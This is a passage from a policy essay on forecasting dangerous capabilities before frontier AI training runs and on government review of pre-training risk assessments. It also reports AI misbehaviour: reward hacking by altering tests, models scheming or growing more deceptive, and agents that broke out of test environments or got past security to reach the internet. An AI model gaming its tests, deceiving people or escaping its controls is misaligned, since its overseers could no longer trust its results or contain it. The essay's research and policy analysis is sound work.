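where C is compute and the researchers fit A and α separately for each test. (For multiple-choice tests, they first subtract what a model would score by guessing.) They used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those behind the fit. Over 12 tests, the average error was about two percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

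Differences in method help explain why the two results seem to conflict. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models in the same way and on a fixed mixture of data, as a careful company would, while Lourie and colleagues compared models from studies that differed in many details. Krajewski and colleagues also left out results less than five points above chance, which removes the region where a sudden jump would begin. Their success therefore shows that a company can predict further improvement in an ability once scores have started to rise, but it doesn't help much with an ability that small models lack completely. The 11-fold step from the predecessor to the example run is also larger than any they tried.

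Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the pessimistic study, have since made better predictions. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, they trained a neural network to extend the learning curves of other models. Its average error was 1.99% over 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula. The network does better partly because it doesn't assume that all abilities follow the same kind of curve.

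These forecasts may also fail if the training data changes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they were trained on the same mixture of data, even if they differ in size or design. The relationship between loss and ability varies widely from task to task, though, and it may change if the mixture does. The company in the mock filing says it will keep the predecessor's architecture, but doesn't say whether it will keep the same data. If the company doubles the share of computer code, its old curve for intrusion tasks may no longer predict the new model's ability.

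The Apple formula also shows roughly how precise the filing could be. Suppose the predecessor solved 30% of the 200 intrusion tasks. With 11.1 times the compute, an exponent α of 0.25 gives a predicted score of 52%, and an exponent of 0.4 gives 63%. The filing's range of 50–65% is therefore about what the company would predict if its small-model results narrowed the exponent to between 0.25 and 0.4. To reach the company's threshold of 75%, the exponent would have to be about 0.6. An official could ask for the small-model results and check whether they rule out an exponent that high.

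### Other evidence available before training

The company's best evidence is usually the predecessor. It is a finished product with tools and full post-training, and outsiders may have spent months looking for its weaknesses. If it can already do something dangerous, the company should assume that a model with 11 times the compute will do it at least as well. The predecessor's limits are much less informative, because its abilities set a rough minimum for the new model's but no maximum.

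Testing a family of small models for dangerous abilities adds a trend to this single point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of models, describes a related use of small models, to forecast whether a larger one will memorise a particular passage from its training data. A false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run, but a missed problem leads the company to train a full-size model that leaks the passage. Missing a problem is also worse than a false alarm when forecasting dangerous abilities, so it makes sense to tune those forecasts to err towards false alarms.

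Fine-tuning a smaller model can give an earlier warning. A small model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may nearly have the ability but be unable to use it. Engineers can train a copy on examples of the task to see which. If the predecessor solves 5% of the hardest intrusion tasks but a fine-tuned copy solves 40%, the next model may manage something similar without special training. This is only a warning sign, because the copy may have just learned the test. The experiment also requires the company to build a dangerous model deliberately and protect it accordingly.

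Experts can add information that isn't in any curve, such as a new training technique that has just started to work. But there is little evidence on how well they predict the abilities of a specific model before it is built. A company that relies on experts should record their forecasts as probabilities and check them against the results, so that the next assessment can at least report how often they were right.

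The crudest method is to extend the industry's overall trend, which can miss a change in pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the research group's index of general ability grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted only about half of the progress that followed. The acceleration roughly coincided with companies' turn to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before they answer.

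### What a forecast before pre-training misses

In 2023, it was fairly safe to ignore post-training when forecasting a model's abilities. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training and found the same average performance. Most of the model's ability on exams seemed to come from pre-training, so a good forecast for the pre-trained model would have been nearly as good for the finished one.

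This soon stopped being true. The Rupture Brief uses Kaplan's data to compare GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model. They have almost the same pre-training loss, about 0.904, but on Anthropic's internal index of capability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. A forecast based on loss alone would have predicted about the same capability for both.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates this effect in reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equally good pre-training, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, someone who could see only the pre-training plan would miss around half of recent progress.

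Longer reasoning and repeated attempts raise scores further, even after training has ended. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each try, and the tries are independent, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. Krajewski and colleagues found that success on programming problems rises predictably with the number of attempts, and that extra attempts help larger models more. The mock filing doesn't say how many attempts the model gets at each intrusion task, so "50–65%" could describe models with very different abilities.

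Tools have a similar effect. A model that can only write text may fail at a task that it could do with a web browser, somewhere to run code and a program that splits the work among several copies of the model. Some of the tools the new model will use may not exist when the company writes its assessment. The company can at least test the predecessor with the best tools available and compare the results with those from a year earlier, to see how much a year of improvements in tools helps.

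**Traits that appear during reinforcement learning.** Reinforcement learning can change what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, and changes in its tendencies are even harder to foresee. The training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including cheating. A model that has to write working code may learn to alter the tests so that faulty code passes, which researchers call reward hacking. If such cheating earns high scores across many kinds of task, the model may start to pursue high scores in general, even against its users' wishes.

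A loss curve does not predict traits such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in scoring. These traits depend on the training tasks and the scoring software, and the company may not have built either when pre-training starts. Testing small models may not help much, because a model that isn't capable enough to find a loophole can't learn to exploit it.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) is the closest work to a forecast of this kind, though it covers the easier case of predicting whether fine-tuning a model on a given dataset would make it more deceptive, more flattering or worse in some other way. The study used 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour, and kept the five strongest models and some of the datasets aside for the final test. It scored forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the behaviour increased than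 to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

The most successful method scored 0.80. An AI system read through the dataset and rated how strongly it encouraged bad behaviour, and a simple statistical model combined those ratings with how common the behaviour was in general and how prone the model being trained was to it beforehand. Simply asking leading AI models for a forecast produced scores from 0.48 to 0.65. Telling the forecaster how weaker models had turned out after training on the same data also did less well than the most successful method.

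That is much better than chance, but it would be a weak basis for a decision. Bad behaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases. Predicting 22% every time would have given an average squared error of 0.172, and the best method reduced this to 0.134. The study also measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions, which are only a rough guide to how a model acts in practice. It didn't cover reinforcement learning, where there is no fixed set of good and bad answers to read in advance.

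### From test scores to harm

Even with a perfect forecast of the score on 200 intrusion tasks, developers might not know what the score means. MIRI (2024), a Berkeley research institute concerned with keeping very advanced AI under human control, lists questions that developers should be able to answer rigorously. These include whether a test brings out everything the model can do, whether it measures the dangerous ability or just something similar, and whether developers have considered every ability that could cause serious harm.

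The mock filing does badly on the last two. A test has a goal and a solution that somebody has checked, while a real company's network is messy and has staff who may notice an intruder. A model could therefore pass the test and fail in the real world, or do the reverse if the tasks left out the method of attack it is best at. The main remaining risk acknowledged in the filing is a dangerous skill that the tasks don't measure, and curve-fitting can't show how big that risk is.

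The final step, from ability to harm, has little to do with the model. During training, one of the main dangers is that someone will steal the weights. Suppose that security experts put the chance of this between 0.1% and 5%. The top of that range is 50 times the bottom, a far larger gap than that between a score of 50% and one of 65%. After a theft, the harm would depend on who had the model, what they wanted and how well their targets could defend themselves. Companies can build scenarios for this and ask specialists to estimate probabilities, but they can't run small-scale experiments and extrapolate from the results.

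### Deciding without an exact forecast

MIRI told the US Commerce Department in March 2024 that nobody could yet reliably predict what an AI system would be able to do before training it. It quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as calling such predictions a "fun guessing game". Its main worry was that a model could "overshoot" its developer's security measures by turning out more dangerous than they were prepared to handle.

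The statement is older than most of the research described here, but that research doesn't refute it. The successful predictions were for ordinary tests, mostly over modest increases in compute, and for abilities that small models already had to some degree. None of these studies predicted a dangerous ability of a leading model before its training began and then checked the prediction.

A company can decide whether to start training a model without knowing exactly what the model will be able to do. It needs good reason to think that its safeguards will be able to handle the model's capabilities, and that it will find out in time if they can't. Upper bounds on those capabilities, safety margins and tests during training can all help.

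**Upper bounds.** In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest test scores that developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They collected results for about 7,000 models, most of them post-trained by many different teams, and drew a curve above 98% of the scores at each level of compute. On four of six tests, the share of newer models that stayed below the curve was within two percentage points of the expected 98%.

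This deals with part of the post-training problem, because the curve already includes the gains from other people's post-training. But the limit on difficult mathematics kept rising as methods improved. The researchers also found that pre-trained models were already close to the limit on tests of knowledge but far below it on tests of reasoning. A company might therefore trust such a bound more for a model's knowledge of dangerous chemicals than for its skill at planning a cyberattack. The curve also leaves out the top 2% of models, which matter most for a safety assessment. And the researchers tested newer models only within the range of compute they had already covered, so a run as large as the example would need its own bound.

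**Safety margins.** The simplest way to address MIRI's worry about overshooting is to prepare for a more dangerous model than the forecast predicts. The company in the mock filing expects a score of at most 65%, but its security is already adequate for a model that scores 75%. The forecast could therefore be ten points too low and the model would still be protected.

The margin has to cover the increase from one model to the next. The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's earlier policy would not have covered the 11-fold increase from the predecessor to the example run. A company could also skip the forecast and protect the new model as if it had already crossed the threshold. This is expensive and works only if suitable safeguards exist. They may not exist for the most dangerous abilities, in which case the company would still have to rely on its forecast.

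Testing the model at checkpoints during training replaces one long forecast with a series of short ones. The mock filing's ranges imply that the score will rise by about 15 points between 25 trillion and 50 trillion tokens, or three points between tests. The company stops the run if the score goes above 65%. A model that scored 65% or lower on one test would have to improve more than three times as fast as expected to reach 75% before the next.

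That is a reasonable margin for gradual progress, but it is smaller than it looks, because with only 200 tasks luck can move the score by several points. If the tasks are a fair sample, a model whose true success rate is 70% will score 65% or lower about 7% of the time, and in those cases training will continue. Adding more tasks would be an easy way to reduce this problem.

Fine-tuning a checkpoint before testing it, as Salvador proposes, doesn't fully make up for its unfinished training. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model as training goes on, which lowers its loss towards the end. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a model partway through a long run therefore has a higher loss than one that developers planned to train for only that long. So engineers should put a copy of the checkpoint through a short period of these smaller adjustments before they fine-tune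 and test it.

Besides test scores, changes inside a model may also warn that it is about to gain an ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for such signs in a small language model learning to continue a repeated sequence. Before this ability appears, part of the network starts to keep track of the previous token. In 30 training runs with the same settings but different random starting points, this sign came a median of 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15% of the run. The best warning based on loss came only 50 steps ahead. But in an artificial language where keeping track of the previous token was useful for other reasons, the sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop. Requiring a second sign at the same time removed the false alarms.

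These were tiny models learning a skill whose mechanism researchers already understood. Nobody has a comparable list of the internal parts a model needs for hacking or designing a virus. The experiment also shows that no plan can reveal exactly when an ability will appear. The 30 runs had identical settings, yet the ability appeared anywhere from step 5,650 to step 7,400.

Monitoring may also help with the traits that pre-training forecasts miss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a statistical model that uses measurements from the training process to predict later reward hacking, with an AUROC of 0.82. That is about as good as Chen and colleagues' best result, with the advantage that the evidence comes from the run itself. Because the measurements are available only once training is under way, a developer can commit to taking them in a pre-training assessment but cannot yet report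 the results.

A company would have to keep testing throughout reinforcement learning to benefit from any of this. The mock filing schedules its tests by number of pre-training tokens, so the last test would come at the end of pre-training, just before the stage in which the model's score on the intrusion tasks could rise fastest.

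## Why governments might review the assessment before training, and the objections

Companies can't yet forecast a new model's dangerous abilities reliably, and a government that waited a few months could read test results instead. The case for showing officials the assessment before training therefore has to rest on more than the quality of the forecast. It has five premises:

1. A model can do harm before its release, because someone may steal the weights and because the company uses the model internally.
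2. Some safeguards against that harm must be in place before training starts.
3. Governments know things and can do things that the company can't.
4. Competition distorts the company's own judgement of whether a run is safe enough.
5. Sharing the assessment costs little, because the company already holds the information.

Someone who accepted only the premises about harm and safeguards could conclude that the company should write an assessment and keep it to itself. The case for sending it to a government depends on the claims about governments and competition, and critics dispute those claims the most.

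### Harm before release

The most advanced models will exist first inside the companies that build them, and some may never be released. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, that a model able to do AI researchers' work may be worth more inside the company than as a product, because those researchers are its scarcest and most valuable workers. The report concentrates on two dangers. A model might be scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers never intended, while the company relies on it to build the next model. Or, without anyone outside noticing, a company might gain enough power from its internal models to disrupt democratic institutions.

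Theft can happen even earlier. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, adds that thieves could steal a company's algorithms as well as its models, and so do harm even if the company never built anything dangerous itself. Westover, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the companies' current security would not keep out a determined government.

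None of this is a danger on the first day of a run, when the model's weights are still nearly random. For a while after that, the model is less useful to a thief than one that can be downloaded for free. A critic can fairly argue that the danger comes late in training, so a review then would be early enough.

The timing depends on the run. In the mock filing, pre-training lasts 43 days, and the company expects the model to solve 35–50% of the intrusion tasks after half the tokens. If the predecessor solves 30%, a checkpoint of the new model would be more worth stealing than the predecessor after about three weeks. That is very little time to vet staff or rebuild access controls, so a review that began when training did would probably finish too late to improve security much.

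Internal use is a weaker reason to review the assessment before training. Employees can't start using the model until it is useful, and a government could ask for an assessment then.

### Safeguards that can't wait

Some choices are very hard to reverse once pre-training is under way. If a company leaves virus genomes in the data, the model learns from them, and removing that knowledge later is much harder than deleting the files beforehand. Data poisoning causes the same problem.

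A recent delay at Anthropic is the best evidence that security belongs on this list too. In November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly meant to improve protection of the weights and alignment (how well a model's goals match what its developers intend), because Anthropic had decided that its standards of security and alignment were not yet high enough for the next generation. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision.

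According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who moved earlier. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

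OpenAI made similar decisions under more pressure. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that OpenAI stopped parts of its training for two weeks after a security incident in July. In August some of its largest runs were still on hold while it added closer monitoring and stricter test environments. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Both companies could have kept training and promised to finish the security work before release, but they decided that this wasn't good enough.

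Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the company had simply finished pre-training some models and would spend the six weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because someone inside the company would probably expose it. A filing made in the summer, with the planned start date and the chips Anthropic had reserved, would have helped officials distinguish a postponed run from one that was never going to start before January.

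The delay also does very little to slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. But Anthropic's stated aim was security, so the six weeks could be well worth it if the weights are much harder to steal in January than they were in November.

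Not every safeguard has to be ready before training starts. A company can tighten access to a cluster while it is running, and it can't train a model to refuse dangerous requests until the model exists. By the first day, the company does need to have chosen its data, put in place security good enough for the first few weeks, set a firm schedule for improving that security, and decided on the tests and conditions for stopping. Officials with limited time should first read the parts of the assessment that cover these.

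### What a government can add

Belfield sees three benefits in sharing information before training, one of which is that governments can prepare. Until recently, governments first heard of a powerful new model from the company's announcement, and Belfield worries that they will eventually overreact if they are always catching up. With a few months' notice, police could plan for criminal misuse, and public agencies could plan for changes in schools or retraining for workers.

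The next benefit is better risk assessment and management. Officials can cross-check the company's figures, and national cyber agencies can help protect the data and the cluster from spies and saboteurs. The last benefit is accountability. Once a company puts its predictions and promises in writing, others can check after training whether the predictions were right and the company kept its promises. They can also compare companies that file clear information with those that file vague information. Belfield adds that governments want to know that nobody is carrying out a dangerous or secret run on their territory.

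Security is the most convincing of these reasons. A company knows how it guards its data centre, but an intelligence agency may know which foreign service is trying to get in and what methods it uses. The mock filing describes security "that already suits a model at the 75% threshold", and such an agency could check that description against threats the company doesn't know about. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies tell governments about their internal models in exchange for energy and stronger security. The US Commerce Department wanted such information for another reason. In a 2024 proposal that Belfield quotes, it said the government would find it difficult to rely on a model without knowing whether the model could withstand attempts to disable or manipulate it.

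Preparing public services is a much weaker reason for sending a full risk assessment. A school needs a rough release date and some idea of what the model will do. Companies can forecast the date far better than the model's abilities, and a one-page notice could give officials that date. The same notice would be enough for testers planning their calendars. A government needs the full assessment mainly to judge the security plan and to hold the company to its predictions later.

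Officials might also use the information badly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) like the idea of basing rules on assessed risk, but warn in *How to pace the US frontier* that such assessments are subjective, which leaves room for government malice or incompetence. Westover fears that regulators will favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety. How much this matters depends on what the government can do with the document, since an office that can only read it has few ways to favour anyone.

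### Competition and the company's judgement

A company six weeks ahead of its nearest rival loses its lead if it spends six weeks on security. The managers who decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable know that accepting it would keep the company ahead. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI more acute. This is a notable admission from a chief executive, though it is also convenient for one who wants rules for competitors.

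In the November essay, Amodei describes an opposing force, which he calls a race to the top. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then tend to take an interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks drawing everyone into both this race and the race to develop AI faster is not a good tradeoff.

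David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, thinks the companies should deal with the problem themselves. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He argued that the two companies lead the field, so they need neither an antitrust exemption nor a government approval process, and that product liability already gives them reason to be careful. Anthropic's delay two months later looks like evidence for his view, since the company stopped without being ordered to.

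That is only one delay, though, by a company that could afford it. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability and says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, which partly answers Sacks's complaint that an approval process would replace product liability. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but insufficient on its own. For example, if a foreign intelligence service steals a model and someone uses it in an attack two years later, the victims may never learn where the model came from, and a court can't recover more than the company has.

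Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's account of the race to the bottom but argues that the industry should not decide the rules, because Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic and the company could revise them when they became inconvenient. He is especially sceptical of Amodei's plan to give independent evaluators desks inside AI companies. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without those powers, Karpf expects a repeat of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff beside them to eventually apply for jobs at the companies they evaluate.

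Karpf's argument supports a role for government but gives officials little reason to trust a company's own assessment. The company chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and writes the argument for going ahead. A government office would have the same trouble matching salaries, because people who can find flaws in a safety argument could earn far more writing such arguments for companies. Officials who want their country's companies to stay ahead of China's may also be too forgiving of a weak assessment.

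### The cost of sharing

Belfield expects the burden to be small, because a company already knows when, where and how it will train a model and has to plan its tests anyway. At invented prices of $2 an hour per chip and $500,000 a year per specialist, pre-training in the mock filing would cost about $208 million. Ten specialists working on the assessment for two months would cost about $830,000, or 0.4% of that.

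Companies already have the plan for a training run, but they often don't have a safety argument, which their frameworks largely lack. A good filing would therefore require new and difficult work from most companies. It is hard to sympathise much with them, since they would otherwise be spending $208 million on a run without having worked out whether it is safe.

Waiting for officials to review the assessment could cost a company far more than preparing it. If 100,000 chips sat idle for a week during the review, the company would lose about $34 million, or 40 times the cost of preparation. It could avoid most of this loss by filing early or using the chips for other work. Sharing the assessment also exposes trade secrets, and that cost is harder to estimate.

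### Start-ups and China

Sacks's main objection is about which companies the rules would burden. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He means that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that it can easily follow and its smaller competitors can't. A year later he attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

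He has a point about the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A start-up could reach it by renting 5,000 chips of the kind in the mock filing for 29 days, for about $7 million. The example run uses 30 times as much compute. A rule with that threshold would require small companies to write safety arguments for models much weaker than those already on sale.

The objection is much weaker if the rule covers only runs at or near the frontier. According to Kahn, Amodei told his critics in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Lawmakers would have to keep raising a FLOP threshold to preserve such an exemption, but algorithmic progress limits how high they could safely set it.

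Sacks also warns that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that license drivers, would create long queues and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn replies that most people support driving licences and vehicle inspections, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. Those Chinese rules are not about training runs, so they are weak evidence of whether China would accept this particular constraint.

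The size of the handicap depends on how long a review takes. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6–12 months. If each review delayed training by two weeks and a company trained two large models a year, it would fall behind by four weeks a year. That is a real delay, but shorter than the one Anthropic chose to accept for a single model.

Slower American progress would slow China somewhat too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method known as distillation, and could steal American algorithms, so they would have less to copy. The most direct answer to Sacks is that a stolen model could wipe out the American lead at once, and a review that led to better protection might save more time than it took. The competition with China is real, but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*,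 doubts that politicians still regard it as a sufficient reason to do nothing.

### Models and their uses

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to focusing on models. They argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model, because harm depends on who uses it and in what setting. A persuasive email with a link may be an advertisement or a fraud, and the model writing it often lacks the information to distinguish them. On this view, limits on models hinder useful applications and do little to prevent harm, so governments should put more effort into defences where the harm would happen, such as email filters and secure networks.

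Their argument is strongest before training, when the model has no users and the company can only list the uses it intends. An official who tried to predict every misuse from that list would be wasting time. The argument applies much less well to theft of the model, or to a model that breaks into a system during a test without being told to. In those cases nobody downstream has chosen a use, and only the company can prevent the harm at its source.

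Governments could use an assessment without limiting the model. If a company expects its next model to be much better at finding software flaws, a cyber agency could use the warning to help hospitals and power companies fix their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of defence.

### Would a later review be better?

The main alternative is to wait until there is a model to examine. Stix and colleagues recommend that before deploying a model internally, companies share with the relevant government agencies what amounts to a system card, including test results and safety measures. Their proposal draws on the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where oversight also begins before a product reaches the market.

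| Time of review | Best evidence | What the company can still change | Risks it has already taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | The plan, small models and the predecessor | Everything, including whether to train | None from this model |
| End of pre-training | Tests of the new model after some fine-tuning | Post-training, tools and later security | Theft during the run |
| Before internal use | Tests of the finished model | Who may use it, and for what | Theft; misbehaviour in reinforcement learning and tests |
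| Before release | Staff's experience with it | Safeguards for customers; whether to release | All of these, plus accidents and misuse inside the company |

The later reviews are clearly better at establishing what the model can do, because testers no longer have to extrapolate from small models.

Recent incidents also favour a later review. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that several companies were testing internally broke into outside computer systems. A reader of a pre-training assessment could have asked how the company planned to isolate its agents, but would have had no agents to examine and perhaps no finished test environment. A review at the end of pre-training, before the company gave the model tools and put it through reinforcement learning, would have been more likely to catch the problem. A review just before internal use might have come too late, because a company could argue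 that a test doesn't count as internal deployment, which Stix and colleagues define as making a system available only to the organisation that built it. OpenAI's proposal for safety documentation before frontier reinforcement learning fits these incidents better than a review before either pre-training or internal use.

A review before training leaves time to change the data, strengthen security before there is anything to steal, and cancel or shrink the run before the company has spent the money. Once the company has a $208 million model, its managers will want to use it, and officials will find it harder to object. Westover compares plans that block only dangerous deployments to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected.

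Filing before training also commits the company to a prediction that it can't adjust to fit the results. If the mock filing's forecast of 50–65% turns out to be wrong, officials will know how much to trust the company's next one. If a company first writes to the government after testing its model, officials have no forecast to check.

A government can require reviews at more than one date. Amodei proposes that companies complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model and each time they start using one internally, and that the government be able to block either step. If officials had the staff for only one review, its timing should depend on what worried them most. A review before training is better for preventing theft and bad choices of data, while one at the end of pre-training is better for finding out what the model can do.

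### Critics who want more

Unlike Sacks, the AI Futures Project objects that the proposal would do too little. Lifland supports Amodei's proposed duty to assess risk and the power to block runs, despite "many huge problems" with it. But Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

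Westover raises a stronger objection to pre-training safety arguments, which is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let the work continue, and companies could carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Westover is writing about safety arguments for deployment, but those for training have even less evidence behind them. If a government received a filing and did nothing, the company could tell the public that officials had seen its plans and raised no objection.

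The group would rather limit the resources that go into making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, that independent auditors verify this, and that companies shift much of the computing power they use for capability research to serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Leicht warns that companies could game such limits fairly easily, and suggests combining them with safety standards and speed limits.

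These proposals could draw on pre-training review, so the two are not strict alternatives. A review alone is a poor way to slow the industry down, as the estimated delay of two or three days for Anthropic suggests. But officials enforcing a cap would need to know what each company planned to train, on which chips and for how long, and a pre-training assessment would contain much of that information.

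### What experts think

Surveys offer only indirect support for sending the assessment to a government. In the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, strong support for assessing risks before training was about twice as common as strong support for registering large runs with a state body. The experts in a 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues prioritized assessments before deployment.

Both surveys took place before AI agents started breaking out of test environments, and opinion may have changed since. By late July 2026, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories aren't a representative sample of employees, and their request didn't mention pre-training assessments, but the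 letter is evidence that some employees of these companies wanted government involvement.

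## Notification, review and approval

A law could give officials one of three powers over a training run. Under notification, the company has to tell officials about the run before it starts. Under review, officials also examine the assessment and comment on it, and the company has to wait while they do. Under approval, the company can't start until officials consent. To tell which power a proposal would create, readers can check whether the run may start if the government doesn't respond, and who has to prove what.

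| Power | If the government says nothing | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The run starts as planned | The company, only that it filed on time and truthfully |
| Review | The run starts when the review period ends | Nobody, if officials can only comment. If they can also block the run, they have to show that it is too dangerous |
| Approval | The run can't start | The company, that the run is safe enough |

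Officials can stop a training run under either an approval requirement or a review with a power to block. But when they are busy, unsure or short of evidence, the run goes ahead under review and has to wait under approval.

The company could file the same document under notification, review or approval, since officials need the plan, the forecast, the safeguards and the argument for starting whether or not they can stop the training run. People who argue about pre-training assessments are therefore often arguing about the power officials would have. Sacks's complaint about a "DMV for AI" applies to approval and hardly at all to notification. Belfield's expectation that the burden would be small is most plausible for notification. Westover's fear of a "stamp of approval" applies even to a review without blocking power, because a company can present officials' silence as consent.

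Giving the government more power over a training run may also make the company's risk assessment less honest. A company that only has to notify the government can admit that its access controls are unfinished without losing anything. If the government could block the run because of that admission, the company's lawyers will want to remove it.

### One weak filing under each power

Suppose the company in the mock filing replaces its description of security with one sentence, "We follow industry-leading security practices." The rest of the document is sound, and the company files it on 30 January, 30 days before the planned start on 1 March.

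Under notification, an official may notice the sentence and call the company, and a cyber agency may offer to help. The company can ignore both and start on 1 March. If a foreign intelligence service steals a checkpoint in April, investigators will at least know which model it came from and where the company was training it.

**Review with comments only.** In the first week, officials ask who can copy the weights and what kind of attacker the data centre could keep out. The company replies that 400 employees can read the checkpoints. Officials write back that this is far too many and recommend a delay. The company may still start on 1 March, but its managers now have a written warning from the government. If liability depends on whether a company took reasonable care, as Amodei proposes in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a company that ignored such a warning would find it hard to argue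 in court that it had been careful.

**Review with a power to block.** To block a run, officials need evidence that it is too dangerous. The candid answer about 400 employees would have given them plenty, but the vague sentence gives them almost none. A company therefore does better by being vague, which is a serious flaw in this kind of regime.

The easiest remedy is to start the review period only when the filing is complete. If officials returned the document on 5 February and the company took two weeks to write a proper security section, a new 30-day period would end on 21 March and the run would start 20 days late. At the invented price of $2 per chip per hour, the delay would cost $96 million if the chips were idle, which would deter most companies from filing a vague security section again.

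Under **approval**, the company has to prove that the run is safe enough, which the sentence in this filing doesn't do. The run can't start until the company convinces officials, who don't have to find any evidence or even reply. Approval therefore deals with this filing better than the other powers do, but slow or nervous officials could hold up an excellent filing in the same way.

### The filing as a safety case

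Under approval, and to some extent under review, the outcome depends on how good the company's argument is. A safety case sets the argument out as a main claim, the smaller claims that support it, and the evidence for each of them. For the example run, it might look like this:

- **Main claim:** The run is safe enough to begin.
- **Capability:** The model will stay below the company's 75% threshold. The evidence is the trend in smaller models.
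- **Warning:** If the model improves faster than expected, the company will find out in time. The evidence is the schedule of tests every four days and the rule that a score above 65% stops the run.
- **Security:** Nobody who could do serious harm with the weights will be able to steal them. The evidence is a description of the defences and the results of attempts to break through them.

The weak filing gives no evidence for its security claim. A reader can see this at once, and can also see that a better capability forecast wouldn't fix it. The format's main attraction is that it makes such gaps easy to see. It also lets the company choose its own argument, which is useful while methods are changing too fast for a standard form.

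The main danger is that the writers start from the conclusion and look for support. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that its writers had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire and had assumed from the start that a plane with decades of service was safe.

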